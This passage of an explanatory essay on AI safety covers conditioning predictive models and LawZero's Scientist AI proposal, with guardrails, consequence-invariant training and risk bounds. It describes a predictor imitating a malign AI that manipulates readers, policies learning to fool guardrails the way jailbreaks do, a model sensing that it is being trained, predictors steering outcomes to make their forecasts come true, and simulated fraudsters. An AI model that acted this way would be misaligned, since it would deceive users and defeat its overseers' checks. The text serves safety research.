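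These results are good evidence against the fear that a company could quietly shift its users' politics by changing a chatbot's instructions. They are less relevant to the medicine assistant, which has a chance to influence its patients every day when they talk to it about their medicine. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effect of an AI conversation fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months, but the assistant only needs a patient to believe a false alarm long enough to take that day's pill.

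### Simulating people who behave badly

An accurate predictor of people also has to predict those who lie, threaten and abuse. Some patients will say they took a pill they threw away. A relative may pretend to be the patient to get more sedatives. A developer who wants to know how the assistant handles these people needs a simulator that writes what they would write. Assistants that play users tend to be too polite and patient for this.

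The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows how much a developer can miss by testing a model with a cleaned-up simulator. The trained model would have passed if the developer had tested it only on sensible, independent users. The developer could find the fault only by including the few people the model had learned to exploit.

A simulator that can play both fraudsters and their victims is risky to share. Somebody could copy a simulated fraudster's message and send it to a real person, and it would work just as well as one from a real fraudster. Fraudsters could also practise on the simulated victims.

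### When a request changes who is speaking

A predictor can produce dangerous text even if nobody asks for a bad actor. A developer might skip the policy and have a base model write the reminder directly. The prompt could say that the following message worked on all 20 patients who received it, and the model would continue with the message. Suppose that 95% of the reminders in its training data are gentle ones, which work 70% of the time, and 5% are false alarms, which work 85% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a message with this perfect record is a false alarm is

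$$\frac{0.05\times 0.85^{20}}{0.05\times 0.85^{20}+0.95\times 0.70^{20}}\approx 0.72$$

The predictor has no wish to deceive anyone. It is correctly predicting what kind of message would have such a record.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) applies this reasoning to much harder requests. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever a collection of web text would contain. The model takes the prompt as text that exists, infers what sort of world would contain it, and predicts what comes next. This is called *conditioning*, and it could be very useful because a user could ask for the results of a research project that nobody has carried out.

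A user can give the predictor only observations, such as a title, a date and an author's name, and these can't guarantee that a person wrote the document. The better the work, the more likely an AI system wrote it. An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from exceptional human players in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues worry about a prompt that asks for a complete solution to the problem of making advanced AI safe. If people are very unlikely to produce one soon, the predictor may assign the highest probability to a malign AI author trying to manipulate its readers, and write what such an AI would write.

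Let $q$ be the probability, according to the predictor, that a malign AI capable of this already exists, and let $h$ be the chance that people would produce the document without one. If the AI would certainly produce it, then

$$P(\text{the AI wrote it}) = \frac{q}{q+(1-q)\,h}$$

If $q$ were one in 10,000, a document that people had a 1% chance of producing would come from the AI about 1% of the time. If people had only a one-in-a-million chance of producing it, it would come from the AI about 99% of the time. The predictor would be dangerous if it assigned some probability to such an AI existing and could imitate it well enough to mislead a reader, even if no such AI existed and the predictor were no more intelligent than people.

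How seriously to take this depends on whether real models infer hidden authors so carefully, and the direct evidence is thin. Hubinger and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, and it ended by attributing the article to an AI writer, though they point out that the model's post-training could be responsible. When they gave it future dates, it mostly seemed to write as somebody living in the present would. The experiments by Tice and colleagues are better evidence for a milder version of the worry, that a model can pick up the conduct of characters in its training data without calculating $q$ and $h$. Their models behaved much better as AI assistants after training on stories of well-behaved AI.

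### Keeping the predictor on human authors

Hubinger and colleagues consider several versions of one general remedy, which is to ask the predictor for work by people in ways that make an AI author unlikely.

| Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Describe a world with little AI, for example after a disaster has destroyed the chip factories | A malign AI might already exist and have faked the evidence |
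| Train only on older text and ask only about the past | Gives up recent data and limits what one can ask |
| Remove text written by AI from the training data | Some will slip through, and an AI could get people to write for it |
| Describe a world in which developers used a safe method to build AI | Someone must already know what a safe method would be |
| Split a large task into small, separate requests | Each request is another chance to get a malign author |
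| Accept only answers that a computer can check, such as formal proofs | Most useful answers don't take this form |
| Ask for nothing beyond what people could achieve | Gives up abilities beyond the human level |

People in the strange worlds in the first row might also conclude that they are in a simulation and stop behaving normally, because their world is inconsistent or something wildly improbable has just happened in it. Splitting the task into separate requests helps less than it seems to, because the risk accumulates. If each request independently has a 1% chance of getting a malign author, a hundred requests have a 63% chance of getting at least one. A user also can't feed the answers back in to build on them, because a year's research that appears overnight looks even less like the work of people.

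Asking for less is the most practical remedy. In the medicine example, a developer could ask for a reminder that worked on 14 of 20 patients, which is what a gentle reminder normally achieves. The chance of a false alarm would then fall to about 1%. Hubinger and colleagues recommended never asking for more than the model can do, since that adds risk without improving the answer. They still considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work from language models, because prediction is a simple objective and training on it is less likely to produce hidden aims.

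### Filtering the predictor, or controlling access to it

A developer could also remove every false alarm from the training data, along with fraud, abuse and manuals of manipulation. The predictor would then be safer to release, because it would give a stranger less help. But it would also predict people less accurately, as assistants tend to after post-training, and it would give overseers less protection.

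Suppose a checker blocks any message with more than a 20% chance of leaving the patient with a false belief, and 60% of patients would believe the false alarm. A filtered predictor, trained without examples of people falling for lies, might estimate 10%, so the checker would let the message through.

One answer is to give the unfiltered predictor only to the people who test and monitor the assistant, and give the public the filtered one. Sharing the unfiltered predictor through a service is safer than sharing its weights, because anyone with the weights can run it without limits and the developer can't take them back. But unlimited questions are nearly as bad, because a user who can submit a thousand messages and keep the one with the highest forecast has built a policy with whatever values they choose. The service could forecast only messages that have already passed a check for deception,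 limit how many versions of a message each user can try, and keep a log.

Withholding the predictor has limits too, because base versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen are already public. A restriction protects only what a new predictor adds to them, such as a clinic's private records of how its patients reacted. Those records are what the medicine assistant would find most useful, and probably also what someone trying to defraud the same patients would find most useful.

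Restricting access also gives power to whoever still has it. Hackenburg and colleagues expect persuasive AI to favour large companies, campaigns and governments if they alone can afford the best systems. If everyone can buy access, power may instead go to the suppliers, who can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap access could also help small charities compete with richer rivals. A company that keeps an accurate predictor of people to itself raises the same problem, because it can learn things about what influences its users that outsiders can't find out.

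The strongest reason to share the predictor is that outside auditors could use it. Velez and colleagues argue that auditors could detect covert persuasion by asking a chatbot the same questions over time and checking for slanted answers. That should work for a political campaign aimed at everybody, but it could easily miss an assistant that exploits one user in fifty, unless the auditors can write as that user would. Judging single conversations is harder. Jiang and colleagues trained detectors that recognised exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and an average of at most 62% for general-purpose models. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability that were not in their training data. Telling whether a hidden instruction was behind the pressure also became unreliable when the assistant had been told to conceal its goal.

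Auditors with an unfiltered simulator could generate the rare users, including lonely, frightened and gullible ones, and compare how the assistant treats them with how it treats everyone else. They would also need the kinds of conversation the developer trained the assistant on, because Williams and colleagues found that tests on other material missed the harm. The developer could provide both inside its own secure system, so auditors could run the simulator without taking a copy of the weights.

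## Building a predictor that has no goals: the Scientist AI proposal

A language model trained on human writing predicts what somebody would write, even when the user wants to know what is true. An auditor who asks a simulated patient about a missed pill gets the answer a patient would give, which may be a lie. Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award in 2018, founded LawZero in 2025 to build Scientist AI, a predictor that would answer separately what a person would say and what is true, with no goals that could influence either answer. It is the most developed proposal for completely separating prediction from choice, but it is still mostly theoretical.

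*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) first described Scientist AI as a world model that generates theories to explain data, combined with an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The paper proposes three uses for it: speeding up science, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping researchers build more capable AI safely.

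In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) measure how far a system is an agent by its intelligence, its goals and its *affordances*, the range of things it can do. LawZero wants a system with a great deal of intelligence, few affordances and no goals. The paper defines a goal as a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier trained for accuracy has no such preference, but it would have one if errors about a particular class counted double. By that standard, a model that predicts whether people take their medicine would have a preference if its developer penalised it twice as heavily for overlooking a skipped pill as for other errors.

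In mid-2026 Bengio and colleagues turned the proposal into a formal safety argument.

### Separating what is true from what people say

LawZero would begin by rewriting the training data, a step it calls *contextualization*. Only direct measurements, program outputs, and proven results would count as facts. Everything else would become a *communication act*, which records that somebody said something, along with the source and date. For the medicine assistant, the result might look like this.

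| Source | Statement | Type |
|---|---|---|
| A patient's message | Patient 12 wrote on 3 March, "I took my pill" | Communication act |
| A sensor on the pill bottle | Patient 12's bottle stayed closed on 3 March | Fact |
| A leaflet | The manufacturer stated in 2025 that the drug is safe | Communication act |
| None | Patient 12 took the pill on 3 March | Hidden; the predictor estimates its probability |

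The first three statements are true even if the patient lied and the drug is dangerous. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. If the internet filled up with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them, while a predictor trained on rewritten data should only learn more about the people who make them.

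The training target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the set of probabilities that an ideal reasoner would hold after seeing the data:

$$P_n(\cdot) = P_0(\cdot \mid D_n)$$

$D_n$ is the rewritten data. $P_0$ is the prior, the probabilities before any data, which favours explanations with short descriptions. Suppose patients take their pill on 70% of days. They write "I took my pill" on 90% of the days when they did and on 30% of the days when they didn't. Then

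$$P(\text{took it} \mid \text{said so}) = \frac{0.70\times 0.90}{0.70\times 0.90+0.30\times 0.30} = 0.875$$

If the sensor shows that the bottle stayed closed, the probability that the patient took the pill falls to 0.28, assuming the bottle stays closed on 5% of the days when a patient takes the pill and on 90% of the other days. A user could still ask how likely the patient was to claim to have taken the pill, and the answer would be 72%. Bengio and colleagues argue that rewriting the data loses no information, so a good enough predictor could still recover the next-word predictions of an ordinary language model. Such a predictor would therefore still contain a model of humans.

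The method is less well supported for people's mental states. No instrument records whether a patient believes a false alarm, so the training data would never state it as fact. To give the predictor practice with such statements, Bengio and colleagues require that whenever a record reports a claim, the hidden statements used to explain the record include whether that claim is true. They expect the predictor to favor one hidden fact that explains what many people say over a separate explanation for each person. That is plausible for the shape of the Earth, which many independent measurements also constrain. For a mental state, the predictor could instead learn that "the patient believes the alarm" means that people would describe the patient that way. Such a predictor would be the human simulator from the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and Bengio and colleagues treat its absence as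 an assumption to test.

### Proposing hidden causes

A second trained component, the *explainer*, suggests hidden statements that may bear on a question, and the predictor judges how likely each one is. For a question $y$ in context $x$, with $z$ ranging over the possible truth values of the suggested statements, the forecast is

$$Q(y\mid x) = \sum_z Q(z\mid x)\,Q(y\mid x,z)$$

where $Q$ is the predictor's approximation of the posterior. In practice the system would average over a sample of suggestions, because it could never list them all.

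The explainer might generate the hypothesis that patient 12 moves a week's pills into a box every Sunday. If so, the closed bottle is not evidence either way, and the probability returns to 0.875. If the predictor gives this hypothesis a 40% chance, the forecast becomes 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.6 × 0.28, or about 0.52. The hypothesis is more useful to an overseer than the forecast alone, because the overseer can ask the patient about the box.

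Fornasiere and colleagues argue that nobody has to trust the explainer, which makes the suggestions, because a neutral predictor evaluates them. They compare the explainer to a powerful but untrusted prover whose work a simple, reliable checker verifies. The comparison is imperfect because, although a checker rejects every invalid proof, an explainer can also mislead by omission. If the explainer never suggested the box, the forecast might stay at 0.28 even though the predictor had judged every suggestion correctly.

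### Outer code that acts and withholds

The predictor only returns probabilities. Outer code, called the *scaffold*, controls which questions the predictor receives, which forecast to publish and how to act on the answers, so any goals the system pursues are in code that people can read. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe a scaffold that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The system compares those estimates with limits that people set in advance.

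The predictor also checks its own answers. The designers name a harmful event $H$, and before releasing a forecast $q$ the scaffold computes

$$\Delta = \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{release } q)) - \operatorname{logit} Q(H \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{release nothing}))$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If $\Delta$ reaches a threshold $\alpha$, the system withholds the forecast. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the user gets no number. If the risk without an answer were 1%, $\Delta$ would be about 3.7.

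Because the rule compares odds, a single threshold suits some harms badly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the rule would allow an answer that raised a risk from 50% to 60% ($\Delta \approx 0.41$) but block one that raised a risk from one in a million to two in a million ($\Delta \approx 0.69$). Designers would probably want a different threshold for each kind of harm.

Small increases in risk can also add up. If each of 100 answers raised the log-odds by 0.1 and the effects accumulated, a risk of one in a million would grow to about 2%, even though every answer had passed the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this, and their argument assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were ideal. A developer would have to check that assumption for each use.

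### Training that ignores consequences

As in the clinic example, a predictor rewarded for its accuracy after release could learn to make people easier to predict. LawZero's example is a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game.

*Consequence-invariant training* gives a predictor no incentive to do the same, because the effects of its released forecasts are never used to reward it, penalise it, or select it over another version. The training data stay fixed throughout a run, and the predictor scores well only by approaching the posterior for those data.

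Developers may still train the predictor to answer questions about consequences, such as what would happen after a false alarm. They may also record what happened after release and add it to later training data. But they may not choose between two saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. A clinic would also break the rule if it tried two versions and kept the one whose patients took more pills.

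The requirement covers training, but companies also select predictors by their consequences when they drop a product. If a clinic replaced every predictor whose forecasts upset patients, the ones it kept would tend to be soothing, even if the training of each had been consequence-invariant. This pressure is much weaker than reinforcement learning, but it would build up over many versions.

The formal definition applies the symmetry between mirror-image futures to training. If two futures were equally likely beforehand, swapping them throughout a predictor's answers should not change how training treats the predictor. Bengio and colleagues admit that this symmetry is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

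### How likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor

A randomly initialised network has no goals because it lacks the coordination to pursue any, and an ideal posterior has none either. Training moves the network from its random state towards the ideal posterior, and the worry is that it becomes dangerous along the way.

Bengio and colleagues call a predictor *dangerous* if using it behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of $H$ by more than an agreed amount, compared with never releasing a forecast. They sort all possible predictors into bands by training loss, so that each band contains predictors about equally far from the posterior. Two numbers then matter. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, before training has favoured some over others. $C$ is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. At every step of training,

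$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

The proof is that the dangerous share is at most $C \times R$ in every band, so the overall share is also at most $C \times R$, however training divides its time among the bands. The only difficult part is showing that this product is small.

| Enrichment by training, $C$ | Bound if $R$ is one in a trillion | Bound if $R$ is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
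| 1 | One in a trillion | One in a thousand |
| 10 | One in 100 billion | One in a hundred |
| 1,000 | One in a billion | No guarantee |
| 1 billion | One in a thousand | No guarantee |
| 1 trillion | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The case for a small $C$ rests on consequence-invariant training. Since nothing in training rewards a predictor for what its forecasts bring about, training could favour dangerous predictors over equally accurate safe ones only by accident, for example if the dangerous ones were simpler and training favoured simple networks. Bengio and colleagues also require a minimum share of the training questions to be about harm, so that harmful errors show up in the loss.

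The case for a small $R$ is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In the proposal's example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users, with 100 critical messages to each. The predictor would have to wrongly pass all 10,000 messages for this harm to happen. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all of them would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

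Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem does not assume independence. But I think independence is the argument's weakest point, because neural networks generalise, so one misconception can produce thousands of errors. A predictor that had wrongly learned that flattery is harmless might let all 10,000 messages through. If one predictor in a thousand had that misconception, $R$ would be at least one in a thousand, and a $C$ of 1,000 would remove the guarantee. The normative bias in chat assistants is a real example of one tendency shifting many forecasts the same way, although it comes from the kind of training that LawZero wants to avoid.

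Nobody has measured $R$ or $C$, and Bengio and colleagues say that neither can be computed directly in practice. A randomly initialised network almost never has a low loss, so researchers can't sample accurate networks at random and count the dangerous ones. They could instead search for dangerous predictors among trained networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that $R$ is small, but finding none would not prove it.

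A simpler argument, which uses neither number, is that the system is safe if training gets close enough to the ideal posterior and a guardrail based on that posterior is good enough. This is why Bengio and colleagues claimed in 2025 that their system would become safer with more computing power. A developer can't use this argument to work out how much computing power would be enough.

### What the safety argument leaves out

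The bound covers one danger, that the predictor itself develops hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues leave several other problems open.

- People could misuse an honest predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access and let the public ask only factual questions, and none about how people or other agents would behave. Since a medicine assistant needs to ask exactly that, its developer would need special access.
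- The bound does not cover agents built on the predictor, or several predictors that interact.
- Honest mistakes from too little data or computing power can still cause harm. The bound also judges danger by the ideal posterior, so a side effect that no record hints at would not count.
- Nobody has finished an algorithm for rewriting the data. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve, and note that attacks on the rewriting program itself could get past their defences.

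LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) claims that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. If the paper's assumptions hold, its argument establishes this for the risk of hidden goals. The claim is probably false for misuse, because a more accurate model of humans is also more useful to a fraudster.

### Whether goals could return

A commenter in the online discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that a program for rating chess moves becomes an agent as soon as someone plays the moves it rates highest, even if the program itself doesn't change. The expected-reward formula turns any predictor into a policy in the same way.

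Bengio and colleagues reply that the goal would then be in the scaffold, where people can inspect it, rather than hidden in the weights. That helps an overseer, but it doesn't make the combined system safe. A scaffold that counted only pills would still select the false alarm unless the designers had listed false beliefs as a harm.

The predictor might also develop goals of its own, because accurate prediction may require something like planning, and a network that plans could start to pursue goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that such a goal would have to show up either in the explanations, where people could read it, or as a pattern of coordinated errors, which training penalises. They concede that the network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. In a conference talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power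 Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argues that this partial solution is enough for safety, because such a predictor may withhold knowledge but will not lie when it expresses high confidence.

The Scientist AI proposal also addresses the worry that a predictor might imitate a malign AI. The posterior might well give some weight to the theory that a hidden, hostile AI produced part of the data. But a predictor that gave weight to this theory would also expect the hostile AI to do harm, so its risk estimates would rise and the guardrail would withhold more. This works only if the designers' definition of harm includes what the imagined AI would do.

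### Turning the predictor into an agent

In April 2026 Bengio told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he could extend the design to a capable agent with the same kind of guarantee. The agent would ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal $G$ without causing the harm $H$:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a\; Q(G \text{ and not } H \mid s, a)$$

Suppose $H$ means leaving a patient with a false belief. Of 100 patients who receive the false alarm, 85 take the pill and 60 believe the lie. If all 60 take the pill, only 25 patients take it without being deceived. The gentle reminder gets 70 to take it and deceives nobody, so the agent sends the gentle reminder.

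The harder problem is model exploitation. Bengio said that a policy trained separately from the guardrail could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts, much as people find jailbreaks for chatbots. He proposed using one network for both, with one kind of question for choosing actions and another for estimating harm. The predictor would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep the policy from optimising hard where the guardrail is uncertain. Bengio claimed that the agent would then have only an exponentially small chance of achieving a harmful goal that a randomly initialised network could not achieve.

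This would give up separate weights, the strictest form of separation. A single network would have to learn to choose actions without that training signal influencing its harm forecasts. Dreamer 4 does something similar with a mask and frozen weights, but in a video game. The plan would also work better if the network's uncertainty estimates were higher where its predictions were wrong, although Bengio said the guarantee does not formally depend on this. In Wang's robot experiment, avoiding uncertain predictions led to more collisions.

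The mid-2026 safety argument doesn't settle the question because it doesn't cover agents. In July 2026, LawZero described agentic versions as current research. The claim is best read as a research plan until a proof or a working system supports it.

### Experiments and timing

The one experiment listed on LawZero's research page tested existing language models. Researchers disturbed the internal activations of Llama, Olmo and Qwen models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, while the models processed one sentence. The models could identify that sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes use the same kind of disturbance in training, so a model might be able to use it to detect that it is being trained. The result matters for oversight, but the experiment did not test whether rewritten data make a predictor more honest.

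The evidence for the problem is stronger than the evidence for the remedy. Tice and colleagues showed that models come to behave like the AI systems described in their training text, which is the kind of imitation that rewriting that text is meant to prevent. To test the remedy, Bengio and colleagues propose asking a predictor both whether a claim is true and whether people say it, and checking that its answers stay consistent across paraphrases and translations of the question. They also suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on rewritten data as an early test.

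Wiblin, the podcast's host, reports critics' view that Scientist AI may come too late to matter because AI capabilities are advancing so fast and cost so much to match. LawZero started with $40 million from donors, while AI companies spend hundreds of billions.

Bengio expects training to cost about as much as it does for an ordinary model of the same size, since the networks and the raw text are the same. A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks would roughly double the total cost. He thinks a smaller one could work because it only has to predict harm, but he accepts that a more capable agent might evade it. An agentic version would need about as much computing power as the best current models, which LawZero can't afford by itself.

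He therefore plans to release something useful early. A rough first version would not meet all the conditions of the proof, but companies could add it to their existing monitors. It might catch failures that those monitors miss, because LawZero would have trained it differently from the agents it watches. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.
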